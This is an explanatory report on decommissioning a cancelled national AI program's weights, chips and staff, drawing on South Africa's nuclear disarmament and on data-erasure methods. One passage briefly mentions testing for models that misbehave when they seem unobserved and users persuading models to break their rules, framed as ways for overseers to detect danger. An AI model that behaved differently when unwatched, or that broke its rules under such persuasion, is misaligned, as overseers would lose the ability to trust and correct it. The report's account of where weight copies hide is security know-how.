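# Decommissioning the assets of a cancelled national AI program

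## What is left when a national AI program is cancelled?

A national AI program is an effort led or controlled by a government to build the most capable AI systems, either directly or through contractors. A government that cancels one stops the spending and the training of new models. It still has the model the program built, the computers used to train it and the people who know how to build it. Decommissioning is the planned process of destroying, securing, transferring or repurposing these assets.

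No government is publicly known to have cancelled a national AI program. Writing on the subject therefore relies on analogies (mostly with nuclear weapons programs and nuclear plants), technical results about chips and data, and proposals. Only proposals address how such a program would end, and most come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. Its researchers are advocates as well as analysts, which may affect their judgments of what is feasible.

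### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Nobody can tell from reading them why the model behaves as it does. The weights and the code that runs them together make up the working AI system.

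The weights of a language model start out as random values. Software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. A single chip would take far too long, so engineers load many copies of the weights onto different hardware, feed each copy different data and combine the adjustments. They also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training therefore scatters copies of a model across many chips before anyone has tried to steal or publish it.

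More copies appear later, including derivative models, which people make from the original by further training, compression (storing its numbers less precisely) or imitation (training a new model on its outputs). A derivative model can keep much of the original's ability even when no part of its file matches the original, so a search for the original file would miss it.

According to Barnett, the leading open models, those whose developers publish the weights, are about one terabyte in size. A portable drive holds that much. A government's own model might be several times larger, but the drives needed to store it would still fit in a briefcase.

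The compute cluster, a large set of interconnected AI chips for training or running models, is the bulky asset. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes a single cluster of only a few. This gap causes much of the difficulty in decommissioning, because a government without the large cluster cannot easily make the next model, but anyone with the weights and a small rack of chips can keep using the present one.

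Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that reduce the computing needed for training or make models more capable. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a result that took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 of the same chips two years later, with the same length of run. Some of this progress comes from public methods, so the program's secrets account for only part of it.

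Tacit knowledge is skill that people and teams have but nobody has fully written down, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong, or the memory of which promising ideas failed. It leaves with the staff. Barnett notes that the number of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small. This makes them hard to replace but also easier to keep track of.

### Four fates

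A government can destroy an asset, secure it, transfer it or reuse it. Transfer changes who holds the asset and reuse changes its purpose, so the two often go together, as when a ministry hands a cluster to a weather service. Destroying stored data, known as sanitisation, means making it unrecoverable by overwriting it, erasing the key that decrypts it or physically destroying the device that holds it.

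| | Weights | Chips | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Destroy** | Erase every copy, checkpoint and dangerous derivative | Shred the chips | No equivalent; disbanding a team leaves the knowledge in its members |
| **Secure** | Keep a copy offline and under guard | Switch the chips off, or keep them running under inspection | Keep staff on the payroll, bind them to secrecy, interview them regularly |
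| **Transfer** | Give the model to another agency, an ally or a company, or publish it | Sell or hand over the cluster | Let staff move to universities, companies or other agencies |
| **Reuse** | Run the model for a few approved tasks | Run permitted models or scientific simulations | Assign staff to safety research or to checking other states' compliance |

Some of these options are much closer to being usable than others. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded 35 measures by technological readiness. "High" means no technological hurdle, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. Inspecting data centres at intervals and tracking key researchers both rate high. Securing weights and securing algorithmic secrets both rate medium. Models that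 run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy far less useful, rate low. The grades cover only technology, so a measure rated high, such as tracking researchers, may still face many legal obstacles. None of the 35 measures is for deleting a model that already exists. To prevent dangerous models from proliferating, the paper recommends not training them.

What to do with one asset also depends on what happens to the others. If a government erases the weights but keeps the cluster, the methods and the team, it can train the model again. It can still run the model on rented chips after scrapping the cluster, as long as it keeps the weights. The useful measure is rebuild time, the time the cancelled program would need to regain its former capability from whatever remains.

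### Three reasons for cancelling

Governments mostly end large technical programs because they cost too much or do not work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists several ways a US national project could fail like this. It might need more computing power than the country owns, the gains from automating AI research might be too small to sustain progress, or current methods might never reach human-level intelligence. After such a failure, the ministry has to account for public property, find users for the chips and protect the weights from theft, since a disappointing model may still be worth stealing. It must satisfy its own auditors and legislature. A missing checkpoint would embarrass them and might also be a security breach, but it would not defeat the purpose of the cancellation.

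If the government cancelled the program because it judged the system too dangerous, even one surviving copy defeats the purpose. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do large-scale harm itself, if it could substantially help to develop one that does, or if somebody could modify it into either. On that definition, the suspect items include checkpoints and derivatives as well as the finished model. Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model would run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring. At a minimum, he would have the state monitor inference at the developer and keep watching for weights leaving the premises, but he concedes that this may fail because a copy may have left before the monitoring began.

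Still, a government in this position only has to convince itself that the program has ended. It can send its own inspectors, read its own logs and question its own staff under oath. But it cannot stop anyone else on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government that stops out of fear of the technology therefore has a strong motive to seek an agreement with its rivals, who will be harder to convince that its program has ended.

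A cancellation needs proof that would satisfy an adversary only if it is part of an agreement with a rival. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Chip clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in monitored facilities. The parties would also restrict research towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would check on one another through methods including interviews and whistleblowers.

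The draft lets people keep using existing AI systems, on the assumption that they are safe. So a program that a government cancels early enough under such terms might not have to give up its weights, and the proof would concern its chips and research. Chips are at least physical objects that inspectors can count. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could power the chips down and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose any useful work the chips might have done.

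If the rival fears the model itself, the state will find it far harder to prove that the model has been deleted. Nuclear inspectors use material accountancy, which checks that the material a state has produced equals what it has declared, used and lost. Inspectors can't do the same for model weights, because copying a file uses up nothing. Computer scientists have devised proofs of erasure, protocols by which a device shows a verifier that its memory no longer holds its earlier contents. These proofs cover only the device being inspected, while the rival is worried about undeclared ones. Barnett concludes that a state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it.

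### How a national project might end

Barnett and Scher imagine a US national project created by nationalising AI companies, setting up a new government laboratory or forming a public-private partnership. Its aim is to reach superintelligence first and turn it into a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to impose terms on every other state. If that works, the assets stay in use and the questions that follow are about world order: how to avoid war, how to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and how little interference in other countries would keep things stable. Barnett and Scher regard the strategy as unacceptably dangerous, but describe it because some influential people take it seriously.

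They would prefer a different ending, in which the leadership concludes that the project is too dangerous and starts enforcing a halt, meaning a global moratorium on frontier AI that could last decades. They call the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure behind the halt an Off Switch.

The pivot depends first on noticing the danger. Suggested sources of evidence include tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made untrustworthy, and traps that give a model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved. Another suggestion is to learn from easier problems. If developers cannot stop users from persuading a model to break its rules, they will probably fail to instil anything subtler.

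The project would then have to change direction. Barnett and Scher ask who has the authority to decide this, how to persuade other countries to stop their projects too, and what would lead the people in charge to agree, since they may have to give up power. They see one possible advantage in centralisation: if a handful of projects do all the frontier work, only those projects have to halt. They also raise the possibility of a "verification megaproject" to check compliance worldwide.

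This account leaves open which aspects of the weights, the chips and the staff carry over into the new arrangement and which have to change drastically. If the project became a verification body, it would have good uses for its engineers and its cluster, and perhaps for the model as a test subject. But a rival would see the same retained assets as a program that could restart within months.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) concerns a project under direct US government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive areas. It recommends that the project's leaders keep open the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly. Any member of the technical staff who was worried could have a training run halted through one designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from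 increasingly senior people, and a board would finally decide whether to resume or extend the pause. The President could also order a halt through the designated colleague, but not by remote switch, because the data centres should have no outside network connection. These measures cover how to stop the work, but a paused project still has its model weights, chips and salaried staff.

### Government programs in late 2026

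The United States has two bodies whose names or reputations suggest a national AI program. One is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it coordinates federal policy and must report to the President within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. It does not build AI. Its name follows an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase in an official title is weak evidence of what a body does.

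The Genesis Mission comes closer. The White House launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* mentions early comparisons with the Manhattan Project and reports commitments of more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies, plus $2.5 billion from industry in computing, model access and other support.

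Genesis is large and government-led, but it does not aim to build the most capable general AI, and much of what it uses belongs to others. Its software agents are "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, while the department adapts and trains more specialised models for fields such as chemistry and materials. The department's timeline of its supercomputers (Department of Energy, 2026) lists one machine in partnership with the chipmaker AMD and two with Oracle and Nvidia. Research teams typically own their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

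Cancelling the program might have little effect on its first open model, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that it will secure the computing and train the model, while the national laboratories supply data and evaluations. Arcee plans to release the weights, partly because a laboratory may need to preserve a particular version on its own machines for years. This is sensible for science, but it also means that no later government can recall every copy once the weights are public.

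If Genesis ended soon, the most likely cause would be a lack of funding. FedScoop reports that Congress had not passed the program's fiscal year 2027 funding by late November, and that both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft recommends at most about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work.

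## What happened to weapons, material and records when states ended nuclear programs?

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. Its government did this in secret and told the world afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, then had to judge from what remained whether South Africa had given everything up. A government that had cancelled an AI program would face similar questions from its rivals. Uranium differs from model weights in ways that affect what can be proved, but the South African case shows in detail what inspectors can establish after the fact.

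### From weapons to ingots

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and the IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) made highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, turned it into weapons at a site called Circle, about 15 kilometres away. The weapons were simple "gun-type" designs, in which a propellant fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another to form a mass large enough to explode.

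*A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) lists one demonstration device, five complete weapons and one unfinished weapon. Kelley was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the designs. Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the program's cost at under 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the exchange rate of the time (Stumpf, 1995).

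By 1989 the case for keeping the weapons had weakened. A ceasefire had taken hold in Angola, where South Africa had been fighting Cuban-backed forces, and sanctions were hurting the economy. F. W. de Klerk became State President that September and asked for a plan to dismantle the arsenal. He approved the plan in principle in November. The AEC shut its highly enriched uranium plant on 1 February 1990, and de Klerk issued his written order on 26 February. Stumpf chaired a committee from the AEC, Armscor and the armed forces that planned the work and kept it top secret.

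South African engineers began dismantling the first weapon in July 1990. They removed the uranium, melted it, cast it into ingots and returned it to the AEC. Melting destroyed the weapon parts' shape, but all the uranium could still be weighed. They sent the last load on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that July as a state without nuclear weapons, and on 16 September it signed a safeguards agreement requiring it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect it.

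South Africa handled the other weapon parts less carefully than the uranium. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), staff sorted these parts by how much they would reveal about the design. They cut up and melted the sensitive ones, and either detonated the explosive ones or broke them down into raw materials. They recorded this in brief handwritten lists and kept no dismantling records for the demonstration device. De Klerk had appointed the academic Wynand Mouton as independent auditor, but Kelley says Mouton largely confined himself to the uranium. Kelley thinks the uranium work went well and calls the rest haphazard. Workers cut the gun barrels to make them unusable but kept the pieces, and they simply stored some heavy metal components.

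Accounts differ on how far South Africa had disarmed when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stumpf said it had fully dismantled the weapons by then, although his own dates put the last uranium transfer eight weeks later. Kelley writes that staff removed the uranium but kept the weapons otherwise intact as a hedge, and broke them up only in 1993. The IAEA reported only that the sensitive parts were beyond re-use by 23 March 1993, which fits either account. Kelley saw the sites that year but was writing 27 years later, and Stumpf had managed the process he was defending. If Kelley is right, a later government could have rearmed by recasting the uranium and putting it back, which is much quicker than building a bomb from scratch.

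### What South Africa did with the documents

De Klerk ordered the program's documents destroyed on 17 March 1993. Staff finished on 23 March, and the next day he told Parliament that the program had existed. South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents and says later observers saw this as an attempt to stop any successor government from rebuilding the technology.

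South Africa claimed to have destroyed every component of the program, including drawings and computer software, according to NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the uranium. IAEA inspectors found remaining drawings and photographs and recommended destroying them. South African officials told the inspectors they had wiped the software that ran the weapons-testing equipment. But Kelley says the mechanical engineers who did the dismantling paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes, and spent little time on the AEC's files. Other staff rewrote some documents to remove the classified parts and keep the knowledge for commercial use.

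Kelley was more worried about Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town where the earliest weapons work was done. It still had computer codes, test facilities and experienced specialists, and he thought it was better placed than the Pretoria sites to start a new program quickly. He writes that researchers have tended to focus on the Pretoria sites because the weapons program itself was based there. A team decommissioning an AI program might likewise overlook what would help most with a restart if its members came from running buildings and machines and treated files as an afterthought.

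South Africa deliberately kept one set of papers, the log books recording each weapon's manufacture and maintenance. Circle preserved them so that outsiders could see that the weapons had existed. Inspectors found that serial numbers on the surviving parts matched the log books and the lists of dismantled components. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections by former inspectors compiled by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the head of the team describes about four days of cross-checking in a vault, for which he needed help because the papers were in Afrikaans.

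The log books were good evidence, but they would also have helped anyone who wanted to build the weapons again. The IAEA team advised South Africa to keep them for three months in case of further questions and then destroy them. Inspectors accompanied truckloads of program papers into the desert, where they burned them. The head of the team acknowledged that "you can't guarantee there are no records."

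The IAEA then lost its own copy of the evidence. It had kept the inspectors' notes, photographs and detailed findings locked up and shared them with no member state. When officials looked for them in 2004, they found almost nothing. Some files turned up in 2008, but according to Kelley a clerk destroyed them the following year. He wrote his history partly from memory because nobody else had a copy.

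The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, recognise what it was for, or restore it faster or more cheaply than making a new one. They used a similar standard for two shafts in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa had dug for underground nuclear tests. The shafts would count as useless once repairing them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones. In July 1993 workers filled them with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete while inspectors watched.

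This standard is close to rebuild time. A determined state could always start again, so the standard requires only that the remains give it no head start. Cutting up a gun barrel can meet the standard, but erasing one copy of a model does not if another exists, because copying the remaining one is far faster than training a replacement.

### How inspectors reconstructed fifteen years of production

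When IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991, they could weigh the uranium that South Africa had declared. PNNL's inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness, meaning that the declared items are there, and its completeness, meaning that there are no others. Completeness was much harder to check because the IAEA had to work out how much uranium the country had ever made.

Material accountancy starts from a simple sum:

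*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + material received or produced) − (material shipped, used or lost + closing stock)*

All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant in natural uranium must end up in the enriched product, the leftover depleted uranium, or losses. If a state has hidden some of the product, the amounts inspectors can account for should add up to less than what went in. The gap is never exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to pipes and filters, so inspectors ask whether it is larger than these errors can explain and large enough to matter. The IAEA judges whether it matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium.

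The uranium accounts for South Africa's two enrichment plants did not balance at first, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent discrepancies" at both. One likely cause was that the AEC had measured its enriched uranium carefully but had no formal system for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which it thought had little financial value. This mattered because, according to Stumpf, the more than 270 cylinders of depleted material held far more uranium-235 in total than the enriched product did. If the cylinders held, for illustration, 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a 2% measurement error would be 40 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity.

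The inspectors were lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, because safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. The AEC at first offered only the operating records of the plant that had made the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors considered these insufficient and obtained the accounts of both plants, the import history, and electricity consumption figures for the years since 1980.

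Inspectors then recalculated about 15 years of production with hand calculators. Thousands of records showed which parts of the plant had run each day, how much uranium had gone in and how enriched the output was. The team used these to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and compared the estimate with the declared amount. This was a useful second check because a state that falsified its list of ingots would also have to falsify years of detailed operating records.

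The records might have been forged, so the inspectors took samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink and agreed in their conclusions. One inspector said he never doubted the records, because after enough reading he could recognise the habits of individual operators. His colleagues measured drums of waste on a hillside to estimate how much uranium they contained.

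In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that South Africa's declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the smaller plant could have produced. The discrepancy at the larger plant, which made fuel for power stations, took longer to resolve. *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos) describes how inspectors found that, for a period, the accounting records understated the uranium-235 sent to the depleted waste store. Accountants had entered inaccurate nominal values, while the operators' records were more accurate. Measurements of the stored material confirmed this, and correcting the figures removed most of the discrepancy.

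The accounts showed how much uranium there was but not what it had been for. In 1992, before de Klerk's speech, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the report mentioned no signs of a weapons program. Inspectors had visited the Kalahari test site, where they saw a corrugated metal building that the air force was said to use for storage. Stumpf later confirmed that South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed over one of the test shafts in 1987.

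Von Baeckmann and his co-authors say that the IAEA recognised that South Africa's large stock of material might have come from an abandoned weapons program. One of PNNL's inspectors recalls that there was too much of it to be just fuel for the country's research reactor. The treaty did not require South Africa to explain how the material had been used, and the IAEA gave priority to finding all of it. South Africa could therefore declare all its material while still concealing the program that had produced it.

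### What became of the uranium and the plants

South Africa declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It used some to fuel its research reactor and planned to start diluting another part to below 5% enrichment in September 1992, with inspectors watching. The rest stayed in storage. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) cites a report, quoting the minister responsible, that the country still had a stockpile, largely surplus from the weapons program. The level of enrichment was still classified. South Africa therefore ended its weapons program without getting rid of all its weapons material, and outsiders rely on continuing inspection to know that the material stays where it is.

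The AEC took apart the section of the smaller plant that produced the most highly enriched uranium. It cleared the building for an experiment in enriching uranium with lasers, which was also subject to inspection. The larger plant kept making power-station fuel until March 1995, when the AEC closed it because it could not compete in an oversupplied world market.

Much of the weapons equipment went to other factories. Armscor's machine tools were useful for ordinary manufacturing once decontaminated, and the IAEA agreed to let South Africa distribute them among different sites instead of destroying them. Inspectors then had to visit those sites to check that the machines were used for peaceful work. In 1993, Kelley noticed that Circle was making magnets of a size and strength suitable for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and suspected that the business might have helped a smuggling network.

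The United States removed uranium from Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire. Under the Megatons to Megawatts agreement, Russia diluted uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The United States stores plutonium cores from its own dismantled warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas.

Each approach leaves a different risk. Removal puts the material beyond the reach of the country that gave it up, but the recipient then has to guard it. The owner can sell diluted material, and anyone who wanted to use it in a weapon would have to enrich it again. Stored material can be used again, so the guards and inspections have no obvious end date.

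Removal works for uranium because a country that ships it abroad no longer has it. A government that sends model weights abroad may still have copies, and the shipment doesn't show whether it does. Nuclear programs have had the same problem with designs. Libya sent equipment abroad when it disarmed, but it had also received drawings and instructions for a bomb from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Khan had stolen centrifuge technology from the Netherlands in 1974, and his network later supplied it to several countries. Removing the drawings from Libya would not have shown how many other copies existed.

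### Why missing weights are worse than missing uranium

Uranium is well suited to inspection because it can't be copied, and making more takes a large plant, raw material and a lot of time. If a country has made 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and inspectors can account for 99% of it, the missing 5 kilograms is well below a significant quantity, and they might reasonably accept it as measurement error.

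This reasoning has limits even for nuclear weapons. If a country had 100 tonnes of nearly pure uranium-235, a missing 1% would be 1,000 kilograms, or 40 significant quantities. South Africa's program was small enough for accountancy to be reassuring, so it is a better precedent for small arsenals than for the largest ones.

Accounting for 99% of the copies of a model's weights is not enough, however many copies there were, because anyone with one remaining copy can run the whole model and make more. The number of surviving copies does affect how easy they are to find. A missing bomb design is less immediately dangerous because its holder must still obtain uranium.

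Uranium is also easier to detect than a copied file. At one test site, the IAEA team picked up a metal fragment from an explosives experiment that should have involved no highly enriched uranium, and a laboratory found traces of it. South Africa explained that workers had made the parts on the same lathes they used for weapons uranium, and the inspectors accepted this. Copying a file may leave an entry in a computer's log, but it leaves no residue on other objects, and somebody who controls the computer may be able to delete the entry.

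Parts of the accountancy method might still help with the cluster. In South Africa, the IAEA team used operating records to estimate the maximum amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. Records of a cluster's electricity use and computing jobs might similarly be used to estimate the most training it could have done, which would help outsiders judge whether a program had trained an undeclared model. The records would not give a useful upper limit on the number of copies of a model, because copying uses so little of a cluster's capacity.

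### What would carry over to an AI program

South Africa's cooperation helped the inspections a great deal. The government let inspectors visit the sites they asked for and gave them a standing invitation, which Stumpf summarised as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". Many of the inspectors had come from Iraq, where they had become used to lies and obstruction, and Kelley says the first meetings were tense before each side came to trust the other. One of PNNL's inspectors remarks that more openness makes it easier to accept gaps in the evidence. It also helped that South Africa had believable reasons to disarm, since its security had improved and it wanted to end its isolation. A government that cancelled an AI program while its rivals raced ahead might have trouble persuading them that it did not want the capability back.

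Even South Africa did not let inspectors investigate its foreign suppliers, including the sources of its computer codes, or ask about the missiles and aircraft that might have carried the weapons. The IAEA also did not want its own staff to learn how to build bombs, so Kelley, who already had American clearance, conducted the interviews about design details and gave the agency only a summary. Some inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons tried aggressively to get the details anyway. Model weights would make this problem worse, because an inspector who copied them would have the finished product rather than instructions for making it.

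South Africa was able to prove its case because it had kept operating records for much longer than the rules required. An AI program would have to start keeping suitable logs before anyone expected it to be cancelled. It would also need some way to show that nobody had altered them, because a laboratory can't date digital records as it can date ink. The most detailed training logs might reveal algorithmic secrets, so the government could have good reasons to destroy the same records that its rivals wanted to see.

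South Africa removed the uranium from its weapons before the IAEA arrived, and destroyed most of the documents in the week before it admitted that the program had existed. Inspectors could still reconstruct much of the history because the uranium, the plant records and the log books had survived. A deleted model might leave no physical remains to examine, so outsiders would have to see the evidence before it was destroyed, and preferably watch the erasure. More than one trusted body should then keep the parts of the record that are safe to retain, so that they aren't lost through a single office move or clerical error.

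Inspections also continued long after South Africa had dismantled its weapons. In 2004 the IAEA revisited the main sites, rechecked equipment and interviewed staff. In 2010, 17 years after de Klerk's speech, it formally concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

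## Can model weights be deleted, and can the deletion be proved?

A government that says it has deleted a model could mean that a particular device no longer holds the weights, that it has erased every copy it knows about, or that no copy exists anywhere. Engineers can erase a device, and for very small devices they have shown how to prove the erasure to someone who does not trust the owner. Erasing every known copy depends mainly on how well the program kept track of its files. A frightened rival would care most about the third claim, but nobody knows how to prove that no copy exists anywhere.

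The evidence on these questions comes mostly from standards for wiping storage, experiments on small devices, and results in cryptography. Schemes for tracking a model's weights from the start of training are only proposals.

### Where the copies are

A program can erase only the copies it can find, and a frontier model leaves them in many places.

| Place | How the copy got there | What a search could miss |
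|---|---|---|
| Training servers | Software loaded the weights onto many groups of chips and saved checkpoints | Checkpoints from abandoned runs |
| Inference servers | Operators installed the model to answer requests | Copies on local drives that speed up a restart |
| Backups | The storage system copied files automatically, often to another site | Old snapshots of files that staff have since deleted |
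| Contractors | The program rented machines or bought in engineering help | Storage that the government cannot inspect directly |
| Test partners | Outside evaluators received the model to examine it | Copies on researchers' own machines |
| Derivative models | Staff trained the model further, compressed it or imitated it | Files that match nothing on the program's list |

Backups complicate deletion because they are designed to survive it. An engineer who removes a checkpoint from the main system may leave last month's snapshot untouched in another building. Before listing the copies, the program would have to stop staff from making new ones and pause automatic backups, or the list would be out of date by the time it was finished.

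The government has to find the models derived from the original and decide which ones to destroy. A compressed version is still the original model, but a small system trained on the original's answers to sort a ministry's mail is probably harmless. The government must either have each derivative tested or destroy them all and lose the useful ones.

### Emptying a device

The usual American reference on wiping storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition, which replaced one from 2014, describes sanitisation as making data infeasible to reach "for a given level of effort", so a method that stops a curious buyer of second-hand drives may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

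Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) set out three methods in the July 2025 public draft of their guide: clear, purge and destroy. To clear a drive, the owner overwrites every location that ordinary software can reach. This stops someone who simply plugs the drive in and looks. It works poorly on flash drives, because they have spare cells and move data around to even out the wear. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900. Overwriting the 900 may leave old data in the other 124. An eighth of a model will not run, but several drives that each retained a different part might together hold most of it. Overwriting the same drive many times, once common with as many as 39 passes, adds very little protection, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it.

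Purging is meant to prevent even a well-equipped laboratory from recovering the data, while leaving the drive usable. The owner usually sends a command that makes the drive erase all its cells, including those that ordinary software can't reach. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command properly, and in an international agreement, the rival would have to trust this too.

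Destroying a drive means nobody can recover the data or use the drive again. Melting and burning work. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, partly because modern drives store so much data in a small area. Shooting a hole through a drive, which they list among emergency procedures, may leave parts of it readable.

Weights in a chip's working memory are less of a problem than weights on drives, since most such memory, unlike a drive, loses its contents when the power goes off. Some drives will also have left the building years before the cancellation, because organisations send faulty equipment back to vendors for repair.

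If the program has encrypted the weights from the beginning, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key, without erasing the encrypted data. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. Destroying one key can disable thousands of copies, including forgotten backups, provided they all depend on that key. This may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because the customer has no access to the physical drives.

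Cryptographic erase works only if every copy of the key is gone and nobody kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, and both conditions are hard to check. Chips cannot normally calculate with encrypted weights, so software has to decrypt them first, and anyone with enough access at that moment can save the result. A typical key is 32 bytes long, which a person can write on paper as 64 characters. Cryptographic erase therefore makes deletion much easier to carry out but, if anything, harder to prove, because a sceptic has to consider hidden copies of the key as well as hidden copies of the weights. The 2025 edition adds guidance on wiping keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys that somebody else manages.

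Following the guide would satisfy most auditors. Chandramouli and Hibbard supply a sample certificate for recording what the organisation wiped and how, and they remind agencies to check whether they are legally required to keep any records before wiping them. But they assume that the organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and they write that it will probably lose control of some drives if it doesn't. The guide also does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, so a military AI program might follow the National Security Agency's specifications instead.

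### Proving that a device is empty

A certificate of deletion requires trust in the person who signs it. Proofs of erasure are meant to remove that requirement by having the device perform a task it could not perform if it still held its old data.

The simplest version dates from 2010. An inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything else to store it. The inspector then sends a key and asks for a keyed digest, a short code that depends on the key and all of the data. Because the key arrives after the data, the device must still have all of the data to calculate the digest. If it had the key from the start, it could calculate the digest as the data arrived, without storing the data or erasing its old contents. The inspector calculates the same digest independently and compares the two.

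Researchers developed these protocols to clear malicious software from cheap internet-connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the inspector, communicating over Bluetooth. The tests erased 2 kilobytes on two of the devices and up to 8 kilobytes on the third. With the fastest digest function for each protocol, the runs took between 1.3 and 31.1 seconds.

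The 1.3-second protocol guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The original fill-and-digest protocol aims to erase all of it and took 23.2 seconds for 8 kilobytes on the same device. Even then, a little memory must survive to hold the program that calculates the digest. Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that this kind of erasure is not meant to withstand a forensic laboratory. It shows that the device can no longer read its old data, but someone with a microscope might still be able to.

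Suppose a data centre's cluster has one exabyte of storage, or a million terabytes, and inspectors can fill it with random-looking data at one terabyte per second. Filling it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The inspectors would not need an exabyte of storage themselves, because they could generate the data from a short secret number and generate it again for the check. Losing the cluster for a fortnight is acceptable for an arms-control agreement, so time is not the main obstacle.

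A more serious difficulty is that the proof does not cover all of the memory. In the settings that Gil-Pons and colleagues tested, the protocols with the strongest security proofs guarantee the erasure of 90% of the memory, with a one in a thousand chance of being fooled. The remaining 10% is under a kilobyte on a microcontroller, but on an exabyte of storage it is 100,000 terabytes, enough for 100,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. The guarantee would have to cover more than 99.9999% of the storage to leave no room for a copy. The simpler protocols are designed to cover nearly all of the memory, but inspectors must then be sure that the device is working without outside help.

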